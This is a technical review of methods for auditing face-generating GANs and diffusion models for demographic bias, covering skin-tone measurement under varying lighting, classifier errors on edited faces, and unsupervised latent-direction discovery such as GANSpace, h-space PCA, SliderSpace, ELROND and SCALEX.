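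Suppose a patch of a person's skin has L* = 70 and b* = 15. Its ITA is arctan(20/15), or 53.1 degrees, which is "light". If the lighting dims so that L* falls to 60 while b* stays the same, the ITA of the same person's skin becomes arctan(10/15), or 33.7 degrees, which is "intermediate".

Cutting the light by about 31% is enough to cause this, because by the definition of L* it lowers L* from 70 to 60. The dimmer light would also lower b* to about 13.3, giving an ITA of 37.0 degrees, still "intermediate". When Thong and colleagues used a neural network to relight sample faces, L* moved by up to 6 points. A fall of that size, from 66 to 60 with b* at 15, would also move the ITA into "intermediate", from 46.8 to 33.7 degrees.

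Coloured light causes a different error. At L* = 60, a yellow cast that raises b* from 15 to 20 lowers the ITA from 33.7 to 26.6 degrees, so the skin measures as darker. At L* = 40, the same cast raises the ITA from −33.7 to −26.6 degrees, so the skin measures as lighter and moves from "dark" to "brown". Because the ITA changes sign at L* = 50, warm light brings the measured values for light and dark skin closer together.

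Hue is more stable when the light only dims, because a* and b* shrink in the same proportion and their ratio stays constant. It hardly changed in the relighting test, which varied the direction and strength of the light. Coloured light, however, can shift hue. With a* = 12, the same rise in b* from 15 to 20 moves the hue from 51 to 59 degrees, across the 55-degree line that Thong and colleagues use to separate red from yellow.

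Unsupervised methods readily find directions that change the lighting. Lu and colleagues' leading components included background brightness and shading, and an auditor who measured only the skin's individual typology angle (ITA) could easily label either one "skin colour". One check is to also measure the background and the whites of the eyes. If they darken along with the skin, the direction probably changes the lighting.

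Generated faces seem to be particularly prone to such errors. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) examined models that score pictures for visual appeal. Choosing the best-scoring picture from a batch shifted the ITA by 26.1 degrees for faces from SDXL, a diffusion model, but by only 0.2 degrees for real photographs. The paper links the gap to how sensitive skin-tone estimates are to the lighting and shading in generated images. Lighting may not explain the whole gap, since generated and real faces differ in other ways too. Still, an auditor who had looked only at the generated faces would have reported a large skin-tone preference.

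### A pipeline for generated faces

Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tries to remove the lighting before measuring the skin. The audit covers 3,200 pictures from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, with prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Since the pipeline needs only finished pictures, an auditor could also use it on traversals. It has six steps:

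1. Even out the local contrast in L*, then blend the result half and half with the original picture.
2. Correct the white balance. The program excludes the face, treats the brightest background pixels as white, and applies the correction they imply to the whole picture.
3. Find the largest face and turn it upright.
4. Mask the skin. A model that places 468 landmarks on the face provides the outline. The program cuts out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, and extends the mask up over the forehead.
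5. Sort the remaining pixels into four clusters by colour. Take the largest clusters until they cover at least 36% of the skin, and average their colours, weighted by size.
6. Match this colour to the nearest reference colour on the Monk scale, the Fitzpatrick scale and PERLA, an 11-step scale from research on race in Latin America.

Using the background for the white balance is a good idea, because ordinary methods assume that a picture should average out to grey, and in a close portrait they would partly neutralise the skin colour. But the brightest part of the background may be a cream-coloured wall, and correcting it to white would make the face too blue. The contrast step is also questionable, because it alters L*, the main quantity the audit is meant to measure. Balestrio checked the normalisation only by looking at the results. A test on photographs of people whose skin colour had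 been measured with an instrument would be much more convincing.

Makeup may also skew the skin-colour measurements. Both generators often gave women blush, which the mask includes as skin, and Balestrio suspects this is partly why women's faces measured darker than men's.

Small choices in such a pipeline can change the measured skin tone. Thong and colleagues sort the skin into five clusters and keep the three lightest, to avoid beards and shadows, whereas Balestrio keeps the largest cluster. On a face that is mostly in shadow, Thong's method tends to select the lit side and Balestrio's the shaded side. Balestrio also gives two formulas for the distance to the nearest reference colour, which could produce different results near a boundary. Skin-tone figures from different audits are therefore hard to compare.

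Normalising each image in a traversal separately can also create a skin-colour response where there was none. If the direction changes the background, the white-balance correction will change from image to image. The auditor could instead calculate the correction once, from the starting image, and apply it to the whole traversal. Any lighting change that the direction causes would then still affect the measurements, so it makes sense to report the results both ways.

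Another option is to control the lighting in advance, as Mucher and colleagues do by prompting for a standard ID photo with a clean background, but this is not possible with a GAN that takes no prompt. *True to Tone?* (Schneider, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) tests TRUST, a method that estimates the light from the whole scene and returns an image of the skin without it. TRUST's designers wanted to stop software from mistaking dark skin for light skin in dim light. Schneider and colleagues used the extracted colours to render virtual characters and still found larger colour errors for darker skin. A tightly cropped generated face also shows little of the scene that such a method uses to estimate the light.

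### Classifiers on edited faces

For attributes other than skin colour, most response tables depend on classifiers, and a classifier that works well on ordinary faces can fail on edited ones. *DiffSDA* (Zisling, Naiman and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example, using a video autoencoder with separate static and motion codes. The clips come from MUG, a dataset in which 52 people act out six emotions. The standard test keeps a clip's motion codes, replaces its static code, and checks whether a classifier still recognises the original expression. The classifier was over 99% accurate on ordinary test clips but recognised the original expression in only 81% of the altered clips, compared with 87% for an older method.

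Zisling and colleagues then examined the failures. In their examples, they had combined one person's appearance with another's expression. The result looked right to them, but the classifier labelled it with the wrong emotion. They conclude that the classifier's output for an expression depends on whose face shows it. If Anna's smile appears on Ben's face, it may not resemble any of Ben's smiles in the training data. They show only two such failures and do not report how many there were, and they had a reason to doubt a test on which their own model did not score best. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it applies to any edit that produces combinations of features that were rare in the classifier's training data.

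They replaced the judge with two measures that need no expression labels. One is the average distance between a face-recognition network's vectors for two sets of frames, which indicates whether identity has changed. The other is the average distance between facial landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth, which indicates whether pose or expression has changed. Both would be useful extra columns in a response table, but neither measures age or gender, and the identity measure still depends on a network.

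Gender classifiers have a related weakness, since they also respond to hair and makeup. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tested IBM's classifier on photographs of members of parliament. It correctly classified 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair, but only 75% of those with short hair. When they trained classifiers on faces cropped to exclude hair, accuracy was still lower for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned women, so hair did not fully explain the gap. In a network they trained on CelebA, lip and eye makeup counted strongly toward "female".

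In the invented table, some of the "gender" direction's effect on feminine appearance may be its effect on hair, counted a second time. Scoring the same images again with the hair cropped out would show how much of the effect is due to hair.

Editing a face's skin colour can also change its measured gender. Thong and colleagues lightened faces by moving them along their lightness direction, then ran four gender classifiers on the results. The accuracy of Amazon's classifier on men fell from 94.8% to 90.7% because it labelled more of them female, while its accuracy on women hardly changed. The classifier may be responding to the lighter skin. But the edit was made in StyleGAN3's latent space, so it may also have softened the men's features, in which case the new labels would reflect a real change in those features.

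Muthukumar and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by changing only the brightness of the pixels. Lightening the photographs of dark-skinned women moved the gender score by no more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 87% of cases. That doesn't settle the question about Amazon's classifier, because it is a different system and showed the effect mainly on men. An auditor could settle it by lightening the men's faces in the same way, without the generator, and scoring them again.

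## What principal components of face GANs encode

In 2020, Härkönen and colleagues made the first survey of principal components in a face GAN, StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. Generators have changed a lot since then, but the survey's results served as a baseline for SeFa, LatentCLR and many later methods, and its remarks on bias are among the earliest audit findings of this kind.

### The leading components

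The first component mostly changes apparent gender. The second and third are more entangled. In all the models that Härkönen and colleagues examined, only the first 20 or so components made large changes to pose and viewpoint. Later components changed appearance, background and detail, often quite specifically when the team applied them only to certain layers. The table lists some of the edits the team named.

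| Component | Layers | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | all | apparent gender |
| v1 | all | head rotation, apparent gender |
| v2 | all | head rotation, age, apparent gender, background |
| v0 | 8 | makeup |
| v10 | 7–8 | hair colour |
| v11 | 0–4 | height of the hair above the forehead |
| v20 | 6 | wrinkles |
| v21 | 2–4 | baldness |
| v57 | 7–9 | white hair |

The edits they name for photographic faces do not include skin colour. The only skin-tone edit in their examples (v59, layers 9 to 14) is for a StyleGAN trained on paintings from the website WikiArt, where it may reflect the painters' choice of colours as much as the skin colour of the people they painted. The FFHQ model could still have a skin-colour direction. The team named components by eye, and one component (v8, layer 5) changed lightness and background together, so they could easily have missed a change in skin colour.

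A balanced dataset would tend to put gender first among the components, so its rank need not be a sign of bias. Suppose an attribute divides the codes into two groups whose centres are a distance D apart, with a share p of the codes in one group. The division adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the line between the centres. This is 0.25D² for an even split and 0.0475D², about a fifth as much, if one group makes up 5% of the codes. Real StyleGAN codes don't form separate clusters, so this is only a rough guide. Still, an attribute that marks a small minority will tend to rank low because the minority is small, and an auditor who looks only at the leading components is likely to miss it.

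### Disallowed combinations

Most edits worked on any starting image. The head-rotation edit, for example, turned every head the team tried. But Härkönen and colleagues also found what they call "disallowed combinations", attributes that the model would not apply to certain faces:

- The wrinkles edit aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face.
- The makeup and lipstick edits worked on female-presenting faces and had little or no effect on male ones.
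- When they varied masculinity (v0) and age (v18) together, every combination appeared except a masculine little boy.

They also noticed that at the male extreme of the gender component, the person seemed to be standing in front of a microphone, while the female extreme gave a more frontal portrait. Similarly, making a car sportier put it on an open road, which they link to the backgrounds in marketing photographs.

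Few people would think to test for microphones, so this example shows what a search without labels can turn up. The team concluded that GANSpace "provides a tool for discovering biases that would otherwise be hard to identify", but cautioned that some of the properties it revealed may be desirable, some may be limitations of their method, and some may be undesirable biases of the GAN.

The examples differ in how strongly they suggest bias. Children don't have wrinkles, so a generator that doesn't add them to children's faces is being realistic. It is also unclear what a "masculine" small boy would look like, since viewers judge masculinity largely by beards and jaws. Makeup on men is the most convincing example of bias because some men do wear it. But all of these findings rest on a handful of example images, with no count of how many faces each edit worked on.

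The makeup edit in the table is the gender component applied at a single layer. Adding it to a man's face moves that layer toward the female end of the component, while all the other layers still receive the man's code. When this fails to produce makeup, it is only weak evidence that the generator cannot draw a man wearing makeup some other way.

A response table with separate rows for different groups of starting images, such as men and women, would show a disallowed combination that an average across the groups would hide.

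### Straight edits in a curved space

One explanation is that the edit itself causes such failures. PCA produces straight axes, but the codes that StyleGAN uses may lie on a curved surface. A long step along a straight axis could then leave the surface and reach codes that did not occur in training.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, tested this idea by computing separate directions for each face. Their method, Local Basis, works as follows:

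1. Take a random code z and the corresponding w = M(z), where M is StyleGAN's small first network.
2. Compute the Jacobian of M at z, the matrix that records how each coordinate of w responds to a tiny change in each coordinate of z.
3. Find the directions in w that respond most, using singular value decomposition, a close relative of the eigenvector calculation in PCA.

This is provably equivalent to running PCA on codes very close to w, if M is treated as linear there. The method takes about 0.05 seconds per face.

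Choi and colleagues then moved 10,000 faces along the first two directions of each method and measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. GANSpace and SeFa did well with short steps. With longer steps, their FID rose sharply and the faces became visibly distorted, while image quality fell much less along the local directions. Long steps also added entanglement. A GANSpace edit for glasses began to raise the head, but the closest local direction did not.

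The team also measured the curvature by comparing the leading local directions at different codes. The directions at two random codes differed far more than those at two neighbouring codes, but less than two random sets of directions would. On this measure, a GANSpace component is a compromise between directions that vary from face to face.

Some fixed directions damage images less than others. *Finding the global semantic representation in GAN through Frechet Mean* (2022) averages the local directions into a single set for the whole latent space. Moving 50,000 faces along the direction in this set closest to GANSpace's first component preserved image quality better than moving them along the component itself. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from PCA's choice of axes.

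Among the disallowed combinations, this could explain the microphone, which appears only at one extreme. It fits the wrinkles less well, because an edit that leaves the learned region usually damages the picture, whereas the children's faces changed little.

Following a latent direction in a straight line, however, can make a generator look less versatile than it is. When Choi and colleagues did this with a direction for "old" from StyleCLIP, a text-driven editing method, it added only wrinkles before the image collapsed. The faces aged in more varied ways and stayed realistic when the researchers instead recomputed the local directions after every short step and followed a curved path.

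### Other edits in the same generator

An auditor could also check whether a different edit produces the missing combination. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, looked for edits among the 9,088 numbers that StyleGAN2 computes from w. Each number controls one channel in one layer. To find the channel for an attribute, they took 1,000 generated faces that a classifier scored as clear examples of it, ranked the channels by how consistently these faces differed from the average, and checked the top 30 by eye. This search is supervised, but it also worked fairly well with 10 to 30 examples.

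They found a single channel each for gender and lipstick. They found none for "young", but found one each for grey hair, wrinkles and glasses. Apparent age in this model is thus a combination of such signs, and a component that someone has named "age" may contain any mixture of them.

Wu and colleagues compared their channels with the GANSpace edits at step sizes that changed the target attribute's score equally. GANSpace's grey-hair edit aged the rest of the face, and its lipstick edit changed the lightness of the face. An auditor could easily mistake the second effect for a link between makeup and skin colour. Across 3,000 images, the single channels changed other attributes less than the GANSpace edits did.

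In an appendix, Wu and colleagues report that a lipstick classifier trained on CelebA often missed lipstick on men, and that a grey-hair classifier made the same kind of error with women. They illustrate this with rows of faces on which the attribute gradually fades. If these are edits of generated faces, as the gradual change suggests, StyleGAN2 can put lipstick on a man, and GANSpace's failure to do so was a limit of its edit rather than of the generator. The classifier error could also lead auditors to conclude that an edit has not added makeup to male faces when the makeup is plainly visible. Wu and colleagues avoid this by measuring the change in the classifier's score, whether or not it crosses the threshold.

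### Associations in the training photographs

The other main explanation is that the generator reproduces associations in its training data. If few men in FFHQ wear makeup, training does little to improve how the generator draws them. Shen and colleagues found that attributes are correlated among generated faces much as they are among the training photographs, which supports this explanation. The most direct test, though, is to change the training data and see whether the effect goes away.

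In *Progressive Monitoring of Generative Model Training Evolution*, Prasad, Vilanova and Pezzotti (2024) audited AttentionGAN, which repaints the hair in a photograph black, blond, brown or grey. They trained it on CelebA's hair labels, so its edits are supervised and it has no principal components to name. But they found its biases without labelling gender or age. Every 5,000 training steps, they converted the model's versions of 2,000 test photographs into CLIP vectors, projected these onto a two-dimensional map and looked for groups that drifted away from the real images.

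The model gave blond men more feminine features, with longer hair and brighter lips. Most of the real blond people in the data were women. Grey hair was similarly linked to age, because the real examples were mainly older men. At step 5,000, the model changed little except the hair. By step 15,000 it was ageing the faces, and by step 25,000 it was distorting them, especially those of women. The usual training losses kept improving. Prasad and colleagues explain that a second network checks the hair colour during training and can easily use femininity or age as a cue.

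They then collected about 650 photographs of blond men, 500 of grey-haired women and 500 of grey-haired men from the web, and resumed training from step 5,000. At step 25,000, people with grey hair no longer looked older and blond men kept their short hair, but some darker-skinned men still got pink lips.

This is good evidence that the data caused the drift, since the original run serves as a comparison. But the team judged the improvement by looking at images and the map, and did not score femininity or age. They also describe the FID as improved, but it got worse, rising from 77.2 to 82.4 for blond hair and from 41.0 to 47.3 for grey. The rise may be a side effect of the correction. If most real blond people in the comparison set are women, images from a model that feminises blond men will resemble that set more closely than images from one that doesn't. Auditors should be wary of using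 FID to decide whether a bias has gone.

The experiment used AttentionGAN, not StyleGAN2, and nobody repeated it by adding men with makeup to FFHQ. Still, both the data and the edit probably contribute to GANSpace's disallowed combinations, because the data make some combinations rare and a single straight direction is a poor way to reach them.

### Raters who steer the components

Components also carry social impressions, such as trustworthiness, that an attribute list would not usually contain. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) gave raters a slider that moved a StyleGAN face along one of the first ten components, up to two standard deviations from the mean. Raters adjusted the face to match one of six words: attractive, fun, intelligent, serious, trustworthy or youthful. Five people set each slider, and their averaged answer produced the face that the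 next group adjusted along a different component. The team ran three chains of 50 steps for each word, with 293 raters in the United States.

After one pass through the ten components, a separate group of raters generally said the faces matched the words well, although "trustworthy" was difficult. When the team used components 71 to 80 for "attractive", the faces matched poorly. The leading components therefore contain much of what people use to judge a stranger's face.

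In a second run with US raters, all three chains for "intelligent" ended on a white man. In another run, whose raters were about half Indian and 40% American, the three final faces included a woman and a non-white man. Harrison and colleagues warn that three chains per group are far too few to draw a conclusion about cultures.

The larger difficulty is that a final face reflects the generator as well as the raters. To separate the two, the team asked people to judge the gender, age, ethnicity, clothing and expression of faces from four stages:

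1. 300 photographs from FFHQ
2. 300 ordinary StyleGAN samples
3. 300 samples in which only the first ten components varied
4. 108 faces from the chains

Men and women were fairly evenly represented throughout. In the photographs, the men looked somewhat older than 30 and the women slightly younger. This gap was wider in the ordinary StyleGAN samples, so the generator had exaggerated the association between gender and age before anyone applied PCA. Men were also more likely to wear glasses and formal clothes, and women to smile.

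Suppose raters associate intelligence with age and glasses but have no view about gender. Their chains for "intelligent" would still tend to end on men, because the generator's older faces with glasses are mostly male. We cannot tell from the final faces alone whether this happened or the raters held a stereotype about gender. The ratings of ordinary samples at least show the generator's contribution. They come from counting outputs, as in the audit *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, rather than from following a direction.

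### Directions that researchers withhold

Some of the most relevant findings were not published. Femiani and colleagues, who ran PCA on CLIP's vectors and named the components automatically, report that some directions had "inappropriate racial biases". They withheld these directions as offensive and also discarded directions dominated by an ethnicity or a profession.

They did print filtered word labels for the first 20 components, once for the FFHQ photographs and once for StyleGAN's images. Several labels refer to ethnicity or nationality. One FFHQ component combines "Taiwanese", "Malaysian" and "Filipino" with "Engineer", and a component for the generated faces combines similar words with "Programmer". These labels could reflect CLIP's associations, the faces or both. The edited images would have helped show whether anything besides ethnicity, such as clothing or glasses, changed along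 these directions.

The omissions also make the two lists hard to compare. The FFHQ list has a component labelled "Jamaican", "African" and "Complexion", but the list for StyleGAN's images has no obvious counterpart, and a reader can't tell why. The generator may vary less than its training data in how it depicts Black people, which would be an important finding. The difference could also be noise, because the later components of the two sets barely correspond (the cosine between matching components falls from 0.988 for the first to 0.050 for the last). Or the team may have removed a matching label as offensive.

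Femiani and colleagues had a good reason not to print racist labels beside pictures of faces. But they say their method is effective at revealing biases in data, and the directions they left out are part of the evidence for that claim. They could have reported how many directions they removed, and each one's rank and measured effects on skin colour, age and other attributes, without publishing the pictures. Other researchers could then have looked for the same directions and checked whether they came from CLIP or from StyleGAN.

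## Unsupervised directions in diffusion image models

GANSpace runs PCA on a sample of latent codes, and it isn't obvious what to use as latent codes in a diffusion model. The starting noise is a poor choice because, as with StyleGAN's z, no direction in it stands out, and diffusion models have no equivalent of the network that turns z into w. The noise space is also not low-dimensional, as *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) notes. For a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the noise consists of 196,608 numbers.

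Generation also takes many steps. Researchers count them down from T, when the array is pure noise, to 0, when the picture is finished, so 0.5T is halfway. An edit's effect depends on the step at which it is made. Some sampling procedures add fresh noise at every step, so the starting noise alone does not determine the picture. In a text-to-image model, the prompt also influences the steps, so a direction found under one prompt may have a different effect under another.

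### PCA in h-space

Many attempts to get around these problems use h-space, the activations at the U-Net's middle layer. Kwon, Jeong and Uh proposed it in 2022. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) summarise their findings in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*: adding the same vector in h-space changes different pictures in the same way, a longer vector makes a stronger change, and adding two vectors produces both changes. Kwon and colleagues found their vectors with CLIP and text descriptions, so somebody had to decide in advance what to look for.

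Haas and colleagues replaced the descriptions with PCA. They used a model trained on CelebA portraits, whose middle layer has 32,768 numbers at each step:

1. Generate random faces and save the middle-layer activations at every step.
2. Run PCA separately for each step.
3. Join the first components from all the steps into one long direction, then do the same with the second components, and so on.
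4. To edit a face, generate it again and, at each step, add a multiple of the matching part of the direction to the activations.

The resulting directions changed pose, smile, apparent gender and apparent age. Random directions of the same length hardly changed the picture, and longer random directions ruined it. The team does not name a component for skin colour.

The third step of the method needs care because a component's sign and rank can differ between denoising steps. For example, the fifth component might make a face older at one denoising step and younger at the next. An auditor who repeats the method should compare the components of neighbouring denoising steps before joining them.

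H-space also does not hold all the information about an image, because a U-Net's skip connections carry some of it from the first half of the network to the second without passing through the middle layer. When Haas and colleagues swapped the middle-layer activations of two faces and kept the noise fixed, high-level features such as gender changed places but the backgrounds did not. Skin colour may also partly bypass the middle layer, which would make it harder to find there, but the team did not test this.

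PCA mostly found changes to the whole face, and the smile was the only local one. To find other local changes, the team took a single face and computed which small changes to h would alter the model's prediction most. This is a Jacobian calculation like the one in Local Basis, the method that finds separate directions for each StyleGAN face. It produced directions that open and close the eyes and mouth or raise the eyebrows. These directions had similar effects on other faces. A mask can restrict the search to one region, so an auditor interested in makeup could search only around the lips.

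All of this worked best on portraits, which are centred and aligned. The components were harder to interpret in models trained on churches and bedrooms. Pictures of people in varied poses and settings may well cause the same difficulty.

Haas and colleagues measured entanglement only for supervised directions, using CLIP to score the edits. Their glasses direction changed the glasses score by 0.32, but age by 0.68 and gender by 0.66. Projection, the correction that Shen and colleagues used for GANs, cut the effects on age and gender to 0.13 and 0.07, although the effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. Before the correction, the directions for glasses, age, gender and hats all changed the gender score by 0.66. This looks like a ceiling effect, with each edit pushing nearly every face to the same end of the gender scale.

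### Jacobian directions in the noisy image

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, edit the partly denoised array, x, and use h-space only to measure the effect. The first half of the U-Net turns x into h, and its Jacobian J records how h responds to small changes in x. The team looks for the unit vector v that maximises

‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv

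so the directions are the leading eigenvectors of JᵀJ. SeFa uses the same formula with a fixed matrix of weights, whereas J differs between faces and between steps. The edit changes x once, at a single step, and the model then finishes the picture as usual.

The group developed the method further in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023). The table lists the face attributes that both teams linked to particular steps.

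| Work | Method | Step of the edit | Face attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | PCA in h-space | all steps | pose, smile, apparent gender, apparent age |
| Haas and colleagues | Jacobian in h-space | all steps | eyes, mouth, eyebrows |
| Park and colleagues, first paper | Jacobian from x to h | T | hair colour, hair length |
| Park and colleagues, first paper | Jacobian from x to h | 0.5T | makeup, wrinkles, hair texture, expression |
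| Park and colleagues, second paper | Jacobian from x to h | T | apparent age |
| Park and colleagues, second paper | Jacobian from x to h | 0.6T | expression |

The first paper also reports directions for apparent gender and ethnicity. Park and colleagues named all of them by eye.

The step affects whether a direction transfers between faces, as well as the kind of attribute it changes. At T, the leading directions for different faces are similar, and the researchers could average them or apply one face's direction to another. At 0.6T, a direction taken from one face often failed on another. An auditor could name a hair-length direction once and apply it to thousands of faces, but might have to find and name a makeup direction again for each face. This is inconvenient because makeup and wrinkles were among the edits that seemed to fail in StyleGAN2 for some groups.

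These directions can be entangled too. In one example, a direction for long hair turned a man into a woman, and in another, a beard direction turned a woman into a man. The group attributes this to training data with few long-haired men or bearded women.

Park and colleagues also tried GANSpace-style PCA in h-space, and the faces came out distorted or entangled. This conflicts with the clean edits that Haas and colleagues reported. The two teams used different models, and Park and colleagues first summed the activations over all positions in the image, which discards where each one occurred. Each team was also presenting its own method. Running both methods on the same model would help explain why the results differ.

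One can also train directions in h-space. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) adapts Voynov and Babenko's method, in which a second network predicts which direction produced an edit.

Text prompts make latent directions less general. When Park and colleagues computed directions in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, under 50 prompts, similar prompts gave similar directions. The prompt's influence began to fade at about timestep 0.7T. With the prompt "Lion", all three leading directions made the picture more lion-like. Averaged directions worked only within a single prompt, and some edits caused abrupt changes. For a text-to-image model, it therefore makes more sense to examine how pictures vary under one particular prompt.

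### SliderSpace

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, answer that question in four steps:

1. Generate about 5,000 pictures from one prompt, each with different starting noise.
2. Convert them into CLIP vectors and run PCA on the vectors.
3. For each component, train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to the generator. Training pushes the adapter to move a picture's CLIP vector along that component, whatever the starting noise.
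4. Edit a picture by turning the adapter up or down, like a slider.

As in CLIP2StyleGAN, PCA runs on CLIP's vectors, not the generator's. A slider changes the generator's weights, so it is not a direction in latent space either.

The team mostly used SDXL-DMD, a distilled version of SDXL that was retrained to finish a picture in only four steps. Finding 64 sliders took under two hours on one graphics card. Pictures made with three random sliders were more varied than ordinary SDXL-DMD pictures, and people who compared grids of both judged the slider pictures more diverse 72% of the time. Comparing diversity is a sensible test for a creative tool, but the result also means that an auditor can't treat slider pictures as representative of the model's ordinary outputs.

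For the prompt "person", Gandikota and colleagues replaced CLIP with FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and found sliders for appearance and age. The sliders also worked on the prompts "police", "athlete" and even "dog". They showed example pictures but did not score them for apparent gender, age or skin colour.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can view images, named the sliders from pairs of pictures. It labelled one slider for "Scientist" as "Black Lab Technician". The team notes that the pictures don't show whether the person is a technician or a scientist, so the job title may well have come from Claude. An auditor who trusted the label could report, with no other evidence, that the generator gives Black people lower-status jobs.

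### ELROND

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) object that SliderSpace organises variation by CLIP's standards rather than the generator's, so it could miss differences that CLIP represents badly. To show that the two models disagree, they moved in even steps between pairs of prompts, such as "Person" and "Old person", and tracked the generated images in CLIP's space. Across 700 such paths, the distance between the endpoints was only 17% of the path's length.

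The extra length is weaker evidence of a bending path than it looks. The average cosine between successive steps was −0.47, close to the −0.5 that independent random jitter around a fixed point would give, so much of the extra length may come from small erratic changes.

ELROND takes its directions from the generator itself:

1. Generate 10,000 pictures from a prompt such as "A picture of a person".
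2. Choose two of them. Add as much noise as possible to the first, and have the model estimate the clean picture.
3. Measure the squared difference between this estimate and the second picture.
4. Compute the gradient g of that difference with respect to e, the vector that represents the word "person" in the prompt. The gradient shows how e would have to change to bring the estimate closer to the second picture.
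5. Repeat this for 10,000 pairs and break the gradients down into directions, with PCA or with a sparse autoencoder.
6. Edit by replacing e with e + λd, where d is a direction and λ the strength.

If f is the estimate, z the second picture and J the Jacobian of f with respect to e, the gradient is

g = 2Jᵀ(f − z)

Multiplying by Jᵀ removes every part of the difference that e cannot influence. For example, if two pictures differ in where a shadow falls but no change to e would move the shadow, that difference adds nothing to the gradient.

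Skierś and colleagues first tested the method on a small model of coloured shapes whose true variation they knew. The directions covered 94% to 97% of it. For circles, the method also found two extra dimensions, but the model responded to them, so they seem to be a quirk of the model rather than an error of the method. For "person" in a full-size model, a discovered direction changed the picture almost three times as much as a random one of equal length. A vision-language model was then used to compare pairs of pictures, and it identified the intended attribute as the main difference in about 97% of them, compared with 94% for SliderSpace.

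PCA kept 68 components for "person" in SDXL-DMD. Like SliderSpace's, the evaluation covers diversity and quality and includes no response table for demographic attributes.

### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder in ELROND's fifth step is the main alternative to PCA. It describes each gradient g as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and learns the list as it goes:

a = TopK(W(g − b))

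ĝ = Da + b

The first line computes an activation for every direction, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. The second line rebuilds the gradient from the remaining directions, which are columns of the matrix D. Training adjusts W, D and b to make ĝ as close to g as possible. The directions need not be perpendicular and are not ranked by variance.

The earlier example of age and glasses shows why this can help. Suppose that pairs of pictures differ equally often in age alone, ±(1, 0), in glasses alone, ±(0, 1), or in both together, ±(1, 1). The covariance matrix is one third of the earlier one, which had rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so PCA returns the same two mixtures, (1, 1) and (1, −1), even though no pair differs along (1, −1). A sparse autoencoder with k = 2 can rebuild every difference exactly from one direction for age and one for glasses. But it could also learn a separate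 direction for "older with glasses" if that combination is common enough, so it does not guarantee that each direction captures a single attribute.

The autoencoder's drawback is a much longer list of directions. ELROND's had 2,048 with k = 32 and used 1,854 of them for "person", which is too many to name by eye. The number used also depends on the settings. For "monster", the autoencoder used 1,497 directions when it had 2,048 available, but 9,228 when it had 65,536. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many attributes a model encodes. With both methods, some directions had no visible effect or produced only odd textures.

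According to *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025), Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) train a sparse autoencoder on h-space, trace which of its features produce biased images, and adjust those features to control the bias. Tracing requires a target, such as a gender score, so the choice of features is supervised even if the features are learned without supervision.

ELROND's most useful result for auditors is that a distilled model, SDXL-DMD, could still draw many kinds of picture that it rarely produced by default. Skierś and colleagues measured recall, roughly the share of the variety in one set of pictures that another set covers. For "person", ordinary pictures from SDXL-DMD covered 13% of the variety in those from SDXL. Adding three random directions from the sparse autoencoder raised this to 56%, compared with 50% for PCA and 39% for SliderSpace. The pictures also became somewhat less faithful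 to SDXL's, with precision falling from 0.12 to 0.08. The figures don't show whether the missing variety was in age, skin colour, clothing or something else.

### SCALEX

SCALEX removes the need to name directions by starting from words. It works as follows:

1. Write a prompt, such as "a female doctor".
2. Attach an add-on called LCM-LoRA, which lets the generator estimate the finished picture in a single step. Without it, the activations depend heavily on the step.
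3. Record the h-space activations during that step.
4. Compare the vectors for different prompts by their cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way.

Each vector comes with its prompt as a name, and the method requires no new training. To measure a gender gap, Zeng and colleagues take a neutral prompt and add "female" or "male" to it. The gap is

Δ = d(h_female, h_neutral) − d(h_male, h_neutral)

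where d is the cosine distance. A positive gap means that the neutral prompt lies closer to the male version. ChatGPT supplied ten prompts for each of ten professions, and the team averaged the gaps. They then generated pictures from the neutral prompts and had CLIP classify the people in them, which it did with 96% accuracy on 1,800 pictures that they had labelled by hand.

| Profession | Gap, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Female images | Gap, SDXL | Female images |
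|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% | 0.0107 | 60% |
| Scientist | 0.0088 | 42% | 0.0172 | 33% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12% | 0.0185 | 3% |
| Lawyer | 0.0145 | 25% | 0.0398 | 10% |
| Farmer | 0.0153 | 23% | 0.0472 | 10% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45% | 0.0371 | 23% |
| Police officer | 0.0295 | 10% | 0.0616 | 7% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 2% | 0.0428 | 7% |
| Construction worker | 0.0428 | 2% | 0.0736 | 0% |
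| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2% | 0.0917 | 0% |

Across the ten professions, a larger gap generally goes with fewer women, with a correlation of −0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 for SDXL. There are large exceptions, such as "chef", which has a smaller gap than "doctor" in both models but produces far fewer women. In SDXL, "teacher" leans male by its gap, yet 60% of the pictures show women, so a gap of zero does not correspond to an even split. The gap is useful for deciding which prompts to examine first, but it can't replace counting the outputs.

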